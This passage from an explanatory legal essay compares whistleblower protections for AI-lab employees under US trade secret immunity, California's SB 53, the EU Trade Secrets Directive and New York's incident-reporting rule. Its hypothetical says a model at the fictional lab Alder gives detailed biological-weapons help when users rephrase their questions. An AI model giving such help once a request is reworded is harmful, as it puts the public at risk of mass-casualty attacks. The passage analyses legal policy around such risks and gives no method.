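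This immunity is valuable but narrow. It covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and a developer can do something dangerous without breaking any law. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, an independent researcher or a rival lab with the same problem. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open.

Even an employee who qualifies for immunity may have to prove it in court, and that prospect might well make an engineer hesitate to report unlawful conduct. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer, and he said he was reporting unlawful conduct. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim at the start because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

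SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting employees at frontier developers who warn the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer might not qualify.

Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive is broader than § 1833(b) because it doesn't limit the defence to confidential reports to officials and lawyers, so it could protect someone who went to a newspaper. A court must reject a trade secret claim if the defendant revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, or was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, which includes media freedom. Other exceptions cover workers who need to inform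 their representatives and people protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

Suppose an engineer at Alder learns that a new model gives detailed help with biological weapons when users rephrase their questions, and that Alder plans to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, § 1833(b) probably won't protect her, even if she tells only a government official. In Europe she could argue that the release is wrongdoing and that she acted in the public interest, though a judge would have to decide whether "wrongdoing" covers a lawful business decision. Neither law would likely protect her if she posted the weights online, because she could reveal the problem without giving everyone the model.

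These rules help people who are willing to come forward, but they don't require the developer to disclose anything. If Alder's managers and engineers all agree to keep a bad test result secret, the whistleblower rules have no effect. A duty to report, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for safety incidents, addresses that problem more directly, if the result counts as an incident.
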